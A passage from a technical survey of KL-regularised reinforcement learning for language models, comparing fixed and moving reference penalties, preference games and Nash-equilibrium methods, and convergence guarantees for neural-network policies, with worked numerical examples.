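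How much averaging helps depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and one is better by 0.1, but each step estimates the difference with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5. A learner that used only the latest estimate would prefer the wrong response 42% of the time. After 100 re-centred steps, the average has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the chance of preferring the wrong response is about 2%. The geometric mixture gradually discounts old estimates. At α = 0.8, this is equivalent to averaging about nine equally weighted steps, so in the long run it prefers the wrong response about 27% of the time. However, its preference is weaker than under complete replacement. If the average over 100 steps favours the wrong response by just 0.02, complete replacement at β = 0.5 gives that response a probability of 98%.

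An error that repeats at every step doesn't average out. If C is always scored at 0.4 instead of 1 during training, complete replacement converges to B and has a permanent shortfall of 0.5. The same error has a much smaller effect under a fixed penalty at β = 0.5, where expected reward falls from 0.16 to 0.12. Complete replacement is still the better choice here because its reward is 0.5, even though it is more sensitive to the error.

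Old data are one source of repeated error. Liu analyses an update that measures the policy's movement from one policy but averages over responses drawn from another, without correcting for the difference. This typically biases the update toward responses that are common in the data. In the example, the policy after two steps gives C a probability of 0.26, while the starting policy gives it 0.01. If the third step uses responses drawn from the starting policy, Liu's formula gives C a probability of 0.47, compared with 0.60 for the exact step. Liu shows that rescaling the probability ratios by a free factor for each prompt removes this bias.

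### When steps are only partly solved

An optimiser can also stop before it has solved a step. That step's objective then falls short of its maximum by β times the KL divergence of the computed policy from the exact solution, which follows from the identity for the Gibbs policy. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) states the same identity for a step that is solved exactly but with the wrong reward. A reward error that is the same for every response causes no shortfall. When the errors vary but are small, the shortfall is roughly their variance divided by 2β, so errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 lower the objective by about 0.01 at β = 0.5.

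A small loss in each step's objective can lead to a large loss in the final reward. Suppose the exact solution gives correct answers a probability of 0.001 and the optimiser drops them altogether. The divergence is only about 0.001 nats, but all later steps use the damaged policy as their reference, and none can bring the correct answers back. If the reference had been fixed, the next exact solve would have restored them.

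Bai and colleagues give two guarantees that handle this danger differently. One requires the error in the log-odds of success to stay within some bound smaller than 1/β, at every step and on every prompt. Each step then still raises the success rate, which approaches 100%. An exact step adds 1/β to the log-odds, so a larger β means smaller steps that must be solved more accurately. At β = 0.2, an exact step adds 5, so even an error of 4 leaves a gain of 1. At β = 5, an exact step adds only 0.2, and an error of 0.2 could cancel it.

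The other guarantee requires only a small KL divergence from the exact solution, averaged over prompts, which is closer to what an optimiser can control. The proof represents a success rate p by the angle arcsin √p. It compares the actual run with an ideal run in which every step is exact. At each step, the actual run's relative lag in angle grows by at most that step's angular error divided by the ideal run's angle. A low starting success rate means a small starting angle, so the same error does more damage on hard prompts. The KL divergence limits the square of the angular error, which leads to the bound

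lost success rate ≤ ε + (2π²C/β) × (√D₁ + … + √D_K)²

π is the number 3.14…, C is again the largest ratio between the comparison policy's success rate and the starting policy's, and Dₖ is the loss in the objective at step k. K is the number of steps, which must be at least β ln(3C/ε). Errors accumulate in this bound, and if every step loses the same amount, their combined effect grows with the square of the number of steps. In the earlier case with C = 16, β = 0.3 and three steps, each computed policy must be within about 0.00002 nats of the exact solution to keep the success rate lost to inexact steps below 5 percentage points.

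This is consistent with Vieillard and colleagues' result. Averaging helps when errors are as likely to raise a response's estimated value as to lower it, but Bai and colleagues' bound also covers an optimiser that loses correct answers at every step, and those losses never cancel out.

Combining the bound with an analysis of each step gives the number of scored responses that training needs. The result applies to models whose token scores are linear in their parameters, provided that a small parameter change can represent each step's exact solution. The number is polynomial in response length, avoiding the exponential growth that comes from multiplying probability ratios over every token, but the constants are very large. For responses of up to 1,000 tokens, groups of 16 responses per prompt, C = 16 and a tolerated loss of 10 percentage points, the formula gives a β of about 506, about 3,500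 steps and more than 10¹⁹ scored responses, even when the constant that limits the parameter change takes its smallest permitted value.

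## What do fixed and moving references do when preferences form cycles?

The results so far assume that every response has a reward, but rewards can't always represent people's choices. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes a population that faces three responses, which could be suggestions of coffee, tea and juice. One third of people prefer tea to coffee, one third prefer coffee to juice, and one third prefer juice to tea. Each group is indifferent within the other two pairs and picks at random. Tea then beats coffee, coffee beats juice, and juice beats tea, each two times out of three. Rewards that reproduced these majorities would have to be higher for tea than coffee, higher for coffee than juice, and higher for juice than tea, which is impossible. The population's preferences form a cycle even though no individual's do.

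Training still produces a reward model from such data, but the rewards depend on small details of the data. If the groups are exactly equal in size and every pair appears equally often, all three drinks get the same reward, and the policy stays at its starting point under either a fixed or a re-centred penalty. Coffee gets the highest reward if the first group is slightly smaller than the others, and tea does if it is slightly larger. With re-centring, a tiny difference in group size would therefore lead the policy to choose one drink with certainty.

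The outcome also depends on the responses in the training data. In rock-paper-scissors, a response wins with probability 1, 1/2 or 0. Suppose the reference plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, and a Bradley–Terry model learns from contests between pairs of its responses. Paper mostly meets rock and wins, so its fitted reward is 0.91 above rock's, while that of scissors is 0.91 below. Exact re-centred training on these rewards converges to always playing paper, which loses every game to scissors.

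### The preference game

Munos and colleagues drop the reward and train a preference model, P(y ≻ y′), which predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. They treat fine-tuning as a game between two policies. Each policy generates a response to the same prompt, and the payoff to π, P(π ≻ π′), is the probability that a person prefers the response from π. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The two players have the same options and their payoffs sum to 1, so there is always an equilibrium in which both use the same policy, and no opponent beats that policy more than half the time.

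The exploitability of a policy, which replaces the reward shortfall used earlier, is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against it, minus 1/2. In rock-paper-scissors, only the uniform policy has zero exploitability, while always playing paper has the maximum of 1/2. If some reward fits the preferences, a policy that always gives the highest-reward response is an equilibrium, so the game includes the earlier problem as a special case. Its solution also changes more gradually as the population changes. If the first group in the drinks example is one percentage point smaller than a third and the other groups share the difference, the equilibrium gives coffee and tea 33.8% each and juice 32.3%.

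A fixed KL penalty enters the game through both players' payoffs:

P_β(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + β KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

This regularised game has a unique equilibrium. Each player's best reply is a Gibbs policy with win rates in place of rewards, so at the equilibrium

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/β)

The policy appears on both sides of the formula because a response's win rate depends on what the opponent plays. For the reference (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and β = 0.5, the solution is about (0.54, 0.30, 0.16) for rock, paper and scissors. Against that policy, rock wins 43% of the time, paper 69% and scissors 38%. Putting these rates into the formula gives the same probabilities.

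The fixed penalty therefore leaves a bias in this game as well. Paper beats the reference 70% of the time and still beats the regularised equilibrium 69% of the time. At β = 0.1 the equilibrium is about (0.36, 0.38, 0.26), and paper's win rate falls to 55%. The argument that bounded the reward shortfall also applies to an opponent that always plays y:

P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 ≤ β ln(1/π₀(y))

The bound now depends on how likely the reference is to produce the opponent's best response, so a policy can remain exploitable by a response that its reference almost never produces.

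### Why plain updates circle

Now remove the fixed penalty and keep only the proximal term. Plain mirror descent updates the policy against its own latest version:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ))

This is the re-centred update with win rates in place of rewards. In rock-paper-scissors, the action it favours changes as the policy changes. Starting from the reference with η = 2, the policy first shifts toward paper, which beats the rock it began with. Paper reaches 74% after five updates, scissors reaches 86% after ten, and rock reaches 93% after 16. With smaller steps, the policy almost returns to its starting point after each cycle, but every step still increases the KL divergence of the policy from the uniform equilibrium, unless the policy is already there.

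The average of all the policies along such a path can converge even while the latest policy keeps circling, which is called average-iterate convergence. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) show that the combined exploitability of the players' average policies equals their total regret divided by the number of updates. A player's regret is how much more the best single response would have earned over the whole run. With suitably small steps, regret grows only like √T over T updates, so the average policy's exploitability falls like 1/√T.

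For a language model, the average policy is awkward to use. Averaging the weights of two networks does not average the probabilities they give to responses. A developer could store every past policy and pick one at random for each prompt, but Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, note that this takes more storage and inference compute. They want last-iterate convergence so that the final model is enough on its own.

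Cai and colleagues give a general method for turning convergence of the average policy into convergence of the policy being played. Each player plays the running average of the policies its underlying algorithm produces. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, the player can use successive payoffs to work out what that algorithm would have observed. Exploitability after T rounds falls like ln(d)/T, where d is the number of possible responses. Since ln(d) grows only in proportion to response length, the rate looks tolerable even for text. But the policy being played is still an average over the whole history, so the storage problem remains.

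### How a fixed penalty stops the circling

Adding the fixed penalty back gives the two-penalty update, with win rates against the current policy in place of rewards. Game theorists call this update magnetic mirror descent and the fixed reference the "magnet". In the example with β = 0.5 and η = 2, four updates bring the policy to (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), close to the equilibrium of (0.54, 0.30, 0.16).

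Wang and colleagues build on a theorem that Sokota and colleagues proved in 2022. It guarantees that the KL divergence of the current policy from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηβ per update, provided that

η ≤ β/L²

L measures how strongly the win rates depend on the policy. With known rewards, the step size had no such limit because the rewards did not depend on the policy. In rock-paper-scissors, L is 1/2, so the largest permitted η is 4β and the guaranteed factor is 1 + 4β². At β = 0.5, the divergence at least halves with every update. A weaker penalty provides much less damping. At β = 0.1, halving is guaranteed only after 18 updates, and at β = 0.01 only after more than 1,700.

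A weak penalty slows other algorithms less. According to Cai and colleagues, these algorithms need about (1/ε) ln(1/ε) updates when β is set in proportion to a tolerated exploitability ε, as with known rewards. The developer must then know the training length in advance to choose β, and the guarantee covers only the final policy. Reducing β gradually gives a guarantee at every update, but the proven rate slows to roughly T^(−1/4). Cai and colleagues also report a gap in a 2023 proof, which claimed that repeatedly restarting with a smaller penalty gives a rate of about 1/T. That rate holds for only some of the iterations.

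Munos and colleagues' own algorithm, Nash-MD, keeps the fixed reference but mixes it into the opponent. It forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference,

mₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) π₀(y)^(ηβ)

and then improves on that mixture:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ mₜ))

The last iterate of Nash-MD converges to the regularised equilibrium, and the KL divergence between them falls like 1/T, provided the step size η shrinks during training. With a constant η, the policy settles where it is the best reply to the mixture rather than to itself. In the example with η = 1, that point is (0.56, 0.30, 0.14). Nash-MD needs no stored history because the mixture involves only two models, but its limit has the same bias as any other solution of the regularised game.

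### Replacing the reference after each solved game

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) tries to remove that bias. It solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference, and solves the game again. *COMAL* (2024) proposes a meta-algorithm with the same outer loop and claims last-iterate convergence to the equilibrium of the original game. The meta-algorithm can use existing preference-optimisation methods to solve the individual games. Both are proximal-point methods that completely replace the reference at each step.

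The table follows the exact solutions in rock-paper-scissors at β = 0.5.

| Games solved | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best opponent's win rate | KL(uniform ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 70.0% | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 68.8% | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 63.6% | 0.089 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 57.2% | 0.068 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 61.5% | 0.053 |

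The policies still rotate from rock toward paper, but they spiral inward. Near the centre, each solved game turns the policy by about 30 degrees around the uniform policy and reduces its distance from the uniform policy by 13%. A plain update with η = 2 would increase that distance by about 15%. Exploitability can rise from one game to the next, as it does at the fourth game, while the KL divergence from the equilibrium keeps falling. After 20 games, no opponent wins more than about 52% of the time.

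The inward spiral comes from the opponent in the exponent. A solved game satisfies

πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ πₖ(y) exp(P(y ≻ πₖ₊₁)/β)

so the policy responds to where it will be, whereas a plain update responds to where it was. Take logarithms, average once over an equilibrium π\* of the original game and once over πₖ₊₁, and subtract. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves

KL(π\* ‖ πₖ) − KL(π\* ‖ πₖ₊₁) = KL(πₖ₊₁ ‖ πₖ) + [P(π\* ≻ πₖ₊₁) − 1/2]/β

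An equilibrium policy never loses on average, so the last term is at least zero. Every solved game that changes the policy therefore brings it closer to the equilibrium. In the table, the first game lowers the divergence from 0.145 to 0.116, a drop equal to the distance the policy moved, KL(π₁ ‖ π₀).

Wang and colleagues prove a similar decrease and then show that the sequence converges to an equilibrium of the original game, if each regularised game is solved exactly and the first reference gives every response a positive probability. Their proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that the divergence does not fall to zero, so it gives no rate. The linear rate they report applies to the inner updates, which approach the equilibrium of one regularised game. A rate does follow easily for the average of the solutions, whose exploitability after K games is at most β ln(1/π₀(y))/K, where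 y is the response that the first reference finds least likely.

### How completely must each game be solved?

Practical runs solve each game only approximately. Wang and colleagues replace the reference after a set number of updates, because it is hard to tell when a policy has reached the equilibrium. The proof of their convergence theorem for this version takes the interval between replacements to infinity, although the theorem appears to allow any interval. A theorem in the appendix extends the analysis to approximate solutions.

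Convergence requires some condition on the interval between reference updates. If the reference is replaced after every policy update, both penalties measure distance from the same policy, and the method becomes plain mirror descent with a step size of η/(1 + ηβ). In rock-paper-scissors, mirror descent spirals away from the equilibrium.

Their implementation for language models has a further difference from the theorem. To save memory, it draws the opponent's responses from the reference and replaces opponent and reference together. Between replacements the opponent stands still, so the policy is no longer solving a game. It approaches the best reply to the old reference,

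π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(P(y ≻ π₀)/β)

where π₀ is the current reference. This is a plain mirror-descent step of size 1/β. If each interval ran to convergence at β = 0.5, the references in rock-paper-scissors would follow the run above in which rock eventually reached 93%.

Holeček and Lisý (2026) write in *NashDreamer* that they know of no convergence results for magnetic mirror descent when the magnet is switched. Their paper is about imperfect-information games such as poker and does not cite MPO, so they are not judging Wang and colleagues' proof. They do accept that Regularized Nash Dynamics, another method with a periodically updated reference, converges to a Nash equilibrium. That method subtracts the KL penalty from the payoff instead of constraining the update. If each regularised game is solved exactly, the choice of solver does not matter, so the limit result for solved games still holds.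 It remains doubtful whether magnetic mirror descent converges when the magnet is switched after a fixed, finite number of updates, as it would be in practice.

MPO still improved models in practice. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for three rounds on safety prompts and scored the answers with a separate cost model, for which lower is safer. On one dataset, the average cost fell from 6.37 before training to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 after successive rounds. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play reached only −4.18. Keeping the reference fixed also gave worse results, and Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation of the theory. But a fixed penalty with the same β also holds the policy closer to its starting point, so a smaller β might have narrowed the gap. The experiments also provide little evidence about cycles, because they ran for only three rounds and trained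 on safety, which was chosen because it is a single, well-defined dimension.

### Proximal steps toward the regularised equilibrium

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) keeps the fixed penalty and adds a proximal term of strength β/η toward a moving reference, the previous solution. Each outer step solves the game with both penalties. As with known rewards, the proximal term does not change the limit, which here is the regularised equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors at β = 0.5, this method would end at (0.54, 0.30, 0.16), while exact MPO or COMAL would continue to the uniform policy.

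In return, the method has a rate for the outer loop that allows for inexact solutions:

KL(π\*_β ‖ πₖ) ≤ (1 + η/2)^(−k) KL(π\*_β ‖ π₀) + 2ε/β²

π\*_β is the regularised equilibrium, and ε measures how far each step is from an exact solution. At an exact solution, every response has the same payoff once both penalties are included. If the payoffs still differ by up to 0.2 on every prompt, ε is 0.01. The error floor is then 0.08 nats at β = 0.5 but 2 nats at β = 0.1, so a weaker fixed penalty requires much more careful solving.

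A smaller η makes each game easier to solve, because the total penalty is β(1 + 1/η), but it also makes the outer loop slower. With a proximal term ten times as strong as the fixed penalty, η is 0.1, and the first part of the bound takes about 14 outer steps to halve. The extra damping is the reason for adding the term. Tiapkin and colleagues' guarantee for simple self-play needs a sufficiently strong penalty, and the proximal term supplies that strength. (The guarantee for neural networks needs further assumptions about how parameters affect the policy.)

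Nash Prox, the practical version, uses an exponential moving average of the trained model's weights as its second reference, instead of solving separate games. This average follows the model with a delay. The loss resembles that of Online IPO, but with the moving average as an additional anchor. Online IPO's average update equals that of self-play in the regularised game.

Tiapkin and colleagues first tested Nash Prox on a synthetic game in which a small matrix of random numbers serves as the prompt and determines the preferences between actions. No Bradley–Terry reward can describe these preferences. They measured exploitability in the regularised game, averaged over 25 random seeds. Nash Prox, with a moving-average term ten times as strong as the fixed penalty, outperformed Online IPO, Nash-MD and EGPO, which stabilises each update with two steps. All three competitors became more exploitable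 at some points during training. Online DPO, which applies DPO to fresh pairs of responses and so assumes a Bradley–Terry reward, diverged.

The language-model experiment started from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B and trained it with a preference model built on Gemma-2-2B. The larger Gemma-3-27B judged answers to held-out prompts. It preferred Nash Prox to the supervised model 94.3% of the time, to Online DPO 53.4% and to Online IPO 56.3%. The last two advantages are small but larger than the reported uncertainty (99.9% confidence intervals of ±1.7 percentage points).

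The other results fit the theory less well. Online DPO, which had diverged in the synthetic game, beat Online IPO 52.8% of the time. The four models also form a consistent ranking with no cycle, so this test doesn't show whether Nash Prox handles cyclic preferences better. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD and EGPO because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. For Nash-MD, most of that time would go to sampling from the geometric mixture. The comparison also covers only three opponents, but exploitability depends on the strongest opponent anyone could train.

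## Which guarantees fail when the policy is a neural network?

Most of the convergence results so far assume a tabular policy. A transformer instead computes the probabilities of all responses to all prompts from one set of weights, so a change that improves one answer also alters others. The tabular proofs rely on five conditions that may then fail:

- mixtures of possible policies are also possible policies
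- the optimiser solves each step exactly
- some setting of the weights gives that exact solution
- no response becomes too unlikely
- training on one prompt leaves the others alone

### Average reward never falls

One tabular guarantee survives in any policy class. If a re-centred step finds the best policy that a given network can produce, expected reward still cannot fall, because keeping the previous policy πₖ incurs no penalty:

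E[r] under πₖ₊₁ − β KL(πₖ₊₁ ‖ πₖ) ≥ E[r] under πₖ

Average training reward therefore rises by at least β times the divergence between the two policies. The steps must also eventually become tiny. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the divergences of all the steps sum to at most 10 nats, however long the run.

It is enough for the optimiser to end each step with a penalised objective no lower than at the start, even if it doesn't find the best policy. That condition is hard to confirm from samples. With 10,000 responses scored 0 or 1, the standard error of the average reward can be as large as 0.005, so a smaller drop could easily go unnoticed.

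A fixed penalty guarantees less than a moving one. Its exact solution cannot earn less reward than the reference policy, but training toward that solution can lower the reward of a policy that already earns more than the solution does.

The guarantee covers only the average over training prompts. Reward can still fall on some prompts, and the sequence can stop far from the best policy.

### Better policies can be out of reach

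A set of policies is convex if it contains every mixture of the probabilities of any two members. Tabular policies form a convex set. If a better policy exists in such a set, the algorithm can move toward it by mixing in a small fraction s. The reward gained is proportional to s, while the KL penalty grows only like s², so a small enough move is always worthwhile. (This assumes that the current policy gives some probability to every response the better one uses.) The 1/k bound then carries over to any convex class, with the best policy in the class, π_best, as the standard of comparison:

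E[r] under π_best − E[r] under πₖ ≤ β KL(π_best ‖ π₀)/k

If the policy class is not convex, the sequence of policies can stop at a suboptimal one even if the optimiser solves every step perfectly. Suppose a class contains only two policies, which give the correct answer with probability 0.1 and 0.9, and a correct answer earns 1. The better policy earns 0.8 more expected reward, and its KL divergence from the worse one is 1.76 nats. At β = 0.5 the penalty for switching is 0.88, which exceeds the gain, so an algorithm that starts with the worse policy keeps it at every step. With the same β, a tabular policy starting from 0.1 would raise the probability of the correct answer to 0.45, 0.86 and 0.98 in three steps.

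A transformer's policies form a continuous set, unlike those in the two-policy example, but this set is generally not convex. Averaging the probabilities from two settings of the weights may give probabilities that no single setting can produce, and worse policies can separate two good ones. A large β only slows re-centred training in the tabular case, but it can stop progress entirely in a non-convex class, though in the two-policy example any β below about 0.45 would allow the switch.

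Nobody can check convexity for a transformer by listing its policies, but there is no reason to expect it.

### One parameter for two prompts

Even in a convex class, re-centring can ruin some prompts. Suppose half of all prompts ask for a fact and half ask for an explanation. The model can give a short answer, A, or a long one, B, and a single parameter sets the same probability p of a short answer for both kinds of prompt. On facts, A earns 1 and B earns 0. On explanations, B earns 0.6 and A earns 0. The average reward is

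½p + ½ × 0.6(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.2p

This is the same problem as a single prompt on which A is better by 0.2. If training starts at p = 0.5 with β = 0.1, a fixed penalty multiplies the odds of A by e², and five re-centred steps multiply them by e¹⁰.

| Policy | Probability of A | Reward on facts | Reward on explanations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Fixed penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
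| Five re-centred steps, β = 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1.00 | 0.00003 | 0.50 |
| Tabular policy, fixed penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.99995 on facts, 0.002 on explanations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Each re-centred step raises the average reward, as guaranteed, but the model stops giving explanations. The policy class is convex, so the steps converge to its best policy, but that policy earns an average reward of only 0.50. With the fixed penalty, the model keeps 12% of the long answers because training stops earlier. A fixed penalty of 0.02 would do as much damage as the five re-centred steps.

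A tabular proof can treat each prompt as a separate problem, so exact steps on tasks with a checkable answer raise the success rate on every prompt the model sometimes solves. With shared weights, training optimises only the sum over prompts. At p = 0.88, A's adjusted reward (the reward minus the penalty's share for that response) is 0.8 higher than B's on facts and 0.8 lower on explanations. The two contributions to the gradient cancel, so training stops changing the policy even though neither kind of prompt is near its own optimum.

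Independence is the easiest of the five conditions to test. A developer can compare each prompt's reward before and after a step. Lower rewards on some prompts would reveal interference that doesn't show up in the average.

### Exact steps and gradient steps

Sharing parameters does not have to ruin a prompt. In an example by Bai and colleagues, two parameters determine the log-odds of success on two equally common prompts:

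log-odds on prompt 1 = (θ₁ + θ₂)/5, log-odds on prompt 2 = (θ₁ − 4θ₂)/5

At the start, the model solves prompt 1 half the time and prompt 2 at most 1/64 of the time. Raising θ₁ would improve both success rates. But gradient ascent on the average reward, in the limit of very small steps, raises the success rate on prompt 1 to 100% and lowers it to zero on prompt 2. Prompt 1 has a much larger gradient at the start, and following it also increases θ₂, which lowers the success rate on prompt 2. The average success rate never exceeds 50%.

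An exact proximal step instead adds 1/β to both log-odds by raising θ₁ by 5/β. Repeating it brings both success rates to 100%. The KL penalty makes this possible by multiplying each prompt's contribution to the gradient by

1 − β × (increase in that prompt's log-odds since the step began)

Once prompt 1 has gained 1/β, it no longer contributes to the gradient, and prompt 2 can catch up. If the optimiser takes small gradient steps within each proximal step, prompt 2 still gets worse at first. Changing the reference before prompt 2 recovers could therefore make the decline permanent.

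In this example, solving a penalised objective exactly works better than following the unpenalised gradient. A moving reference has no advantage over a fixed one here, because one exact solve with a weaker fixed penalty reaches the same policies.

The tabular proofs also rely on each step being solved exactly when they add up the effects of successive steps. For a transformer, the penalised objective is not concave in the weights, so a vanishing gradient does not prove that the optimiser has found the best policy. Measuring the remaining gap requires knowing the maximum of the step's objective, which involves a sum over all responses.

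### When the weights cannot give the exact solution

In Bai and colleagues' example, the parameters can reproduce every exact step. Consider a different policy, in which one parameter θ gives success probabilities of σ(θ) and σ(2θ) on two equally common prompts, and success earns a reward of 1. At the start, θ = 0, so both probabilities are 50%. An exact tabular step would add 1/β to the log-odds on each prompt, but any change in θ changes the log-odds on the second prompt by twice as much as on the first, so no value of θ reproduces that step.

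The best step is a compromise. Let v₁ = σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)) and v₂ = σ(2θ)(1 − σ(2θ)), both evaluated at the end of the step. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero gives

change in θ = (1/β) × (v₁ + 2v₂)/(v₁ + 4v₂)

Solving this equation numerically at β = 0.5 gives θ = 1.43 after one step and 3.30 after two. A single step at β = 0.25 gives θ = 3.83. A tabular policy would reach log-odds of 4 on each prompt by either route. Here, the two smaller steps give success rates of 96.4% and 99.9% on the two prompts, and the single larger step gives 97.9% and 99.95%.

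The results differ because the weights v₁ and v₂ shrink as their prompts approach certain success. In the first small step both prompts still have influence, so θ ends between 1, which suits the second prompt, and 2, which suits the first. The single large step ends where the second prompt is almost solved and has little influence, so θ comes close to 4, which suits the first.

The rule that k steps at strength β equal one fixed penalty of β/k therefore fails. It held in the earlier facts-and-explanations example only because that example reduced to a single prompt. Training still converges without the rule, since further steps would bring both success rates to 100%, but a developer can't work out the equivalent fixed penalty from β and the number of steps.

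Among the policies the network can represent, each step selects the one with the smallest KL divergence from the exact tabular solution, because a policy's objective value falls below the optimum by β times that divergence. With a moving reference, this approximation becomes the reference for the next step.

Bai and colleagues use a much stronger condition to prove that an update based on old responses stops only at the exact solution. They require that small parameter changes can move every next-token log-odds independently, which rules out cancellation like that between facts and explanations. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so the second token has 50,271 independent log-odds for each possible first token, or about 2.5 billion for a single prompt. The model has only about 1.3 billion parameters, so it cannot meet the condition if all these continuations are allowed.

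### Models with fixed features

Bai and colleagues' guarantee for sampled data applies to a model that is more general than a table but simpler than a full transformer. The model gives each candidate token a after text h the score (logit) θ·φ(h, a), where φ(h, a) is a fixed feature vector of length at most 1 and θ is learned. A transformer has this form if training changes only its final linear layer.

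The theorem requires that, at every reference, the network can match the step's exact solution after every possible text with parameters within a distance B/β of the reference's. The same constant B, which is at least 1, must work for the entire run. With the theorem's β, this distance is 1/(16√T) for responses of up to T tokens, or about 0.002 for 1,000 tokens. The analysed algorithm projects the parameters back into this region after each update, but Bai and colleagues' practical algorithm does not. The theorem also requires fresh responses for each update and probability ratios between one half and two.

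The representation condition holds if the tokens' soft values equal a weighted sum of the features, apart from an offset that depends only on the preceding text. In the proof, a token's soft value is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's possible continuations. Researchers could estimate soft values for sampled texts and try to fit them with the features of a frozen transformer. A poor fit would refute this sufficient condition, but a good fit would not establish it for texts outside the sample. The soft values also change with every new reference.

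A linear approximation of a whole network around its current weights also has fixed features, which are the gradients of the network's token scores. Very wide networks can stay close to such an approximation throughout training. In 2019, Boyi Liu, Qi Cai and colleagues used very wide two-layer networks to prove that a version of PPO converges to a globally optimal policy. This result is mainly of historical interest for language models because the proof relies on the features hardly changing.

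Bai and colleagues say that applying their theorem to a full transformer would require controlling the approximation error. Re-centring makes this harder because small steps can add up. A run of 3,500 steps, each moving the parameters by up to 0.002, could move them a total distance of about 7, so an approximation that is accurate for one step may be useless by the end of the run.

### When the reward model cannot represent the reward

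A reward network can also be unable to represent the truth. Hong and colleagues isolate this problem by letting the policy match the Gibbs formula exactly while the set of candidate reward functions excludes the true one. They define ζ as the worst error, over all prompts and responses, of the best candidate. Their bound on the penalised objective lost over n prompts contains a term proportional to

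nζ²/β

The other term grows only with the logarithm of n and the complexity of the candidate set, so it becomes negligible per prompt. The loss of about ζ²/β per prompt remains however much data the learner collects. If ζ = 0.1 and the constant in front is 1, this loss is 0.02 at β = 0.5 and 0.2 at β = 0.05. For smaller β, a simpler bound of 2ζ is tighter, so the loss doesn't grow without limit as the penalty weakens.

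For problems with H successive decisions, the corresponding term grows as H³. If each of 100 tokens counts as a decision, H³ is one million.

The algorithm in the main theorem adds ζ to its uncertainty bonus, so ζ must be known in advance. Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several guesses and selecting among them, at some additional loss. For a transformer reward model, nobody can measure ζ directly because it is the maximum error over every possible text. Held-out comparisons reveal typical errors, but a large error on a single text is enough to make ζ large.

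### Rare successes and slow gradients

Ordinary gradients push rare responses only weakly, and this problem isn't confined to tabular policies. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and p is the probability of success on a prompt, then

∇p = p × E[∇ ln π(y) | success]

The gradient is therefore at most p times the largest gradient of a successful response's log-probability. This holds for any differentiable policy, including a transformer.

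Suppose one logit controls success and another controls failure. With a learning rate of 1, gradient ascent on expected reward takes roughly 1/(2p) steps to raise the success rate from a small initial value p to 50%.

| Starting success rate | Gradient steps to 50% | Exact proximal steps at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 54 | 3 |
| 0.1% | about 510 | 4 |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 10⁴³ | 50 |

If success requires a particular sequence of tokens, the probability p of producing it typically shrinks exponentially with the sequence's length, so the number of gradient steps needed grows exponentially. Re-centring the penalty doesn't fix this if the optimiser still relies on gradients between re-centrings. The KL penalty has zero gradient immediately after each re-centring, so the first update follows the reward gradient alone.

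Shared weights can help here. Suppose the success probabilities on two prompts are σ(θ) and σ(θ − 6). At θ = 0, the easier prompt's gradient is about 100 times as large as the harder one's. Both gradients increase θ, so the easier prompt speeds up learning on the harder one. A tabular policy would have to learn the harder prompt only from rare successes on that prompt. Whether shared weights help or hurt therefore depends on the prompts, and no general theorem about transformers determines which.

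### A minimum probability

To turn small gradients into a convergence rate, Tiapkin and colleagues use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. For a loss with parameter gradient g, it requires

‖g‖² ≥ 2m × (distance of the loss from its minimum)

with the same positive constant m everywhere. For the loss x², this holds with m = 2. A flat plateau above the minimum would violate it, because the gradient there is zero although the loss could still fall. The inequality doesn't require convexity, so it can hold for functions with complicated shapes.

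For a tabular softmax policy with penalty strength β, Mei and colleagues show that m = β × (smallest probability of any response)². In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the smallest probability at the fixed-penalty optimum is 0.061, so m is about 0.002. After ten exact re-centred steps, the least likely response has probability about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and m is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. With further steps m shrinks toward zero, and the guaranteed rate shrinks with it. Actual progress may still be fine, because the worse responses should disappear anyway.

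Tiapkin and colleagues therefore add a correction to the tabular algorithm. It gives each response a minimum probability, equal to a small fraction of the response's probability under a chosen comparison distribution. It raises any response below its minimum to that level and takes the added probability from the response whose probability is highest relative to the comparison distribution. If the fraction is small enough, the reduction in the KL penalty outweighs any loss in win rate, so the correction never makes the policy more exploitable in the regularised game. Applying the correction to a language model is impossible in practice, because it would require finding and adjusting every complete response below its minimum.

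### Why self-play needs a strong penalty

Tiapkin and colleagues study the preference game from the previous section, with a model that takes gradient steps against a copy of itself. Their proof for exact gradients needs the PL inequality, a limit on how quickly the gradient changes, and the condition

βm ≥ G²

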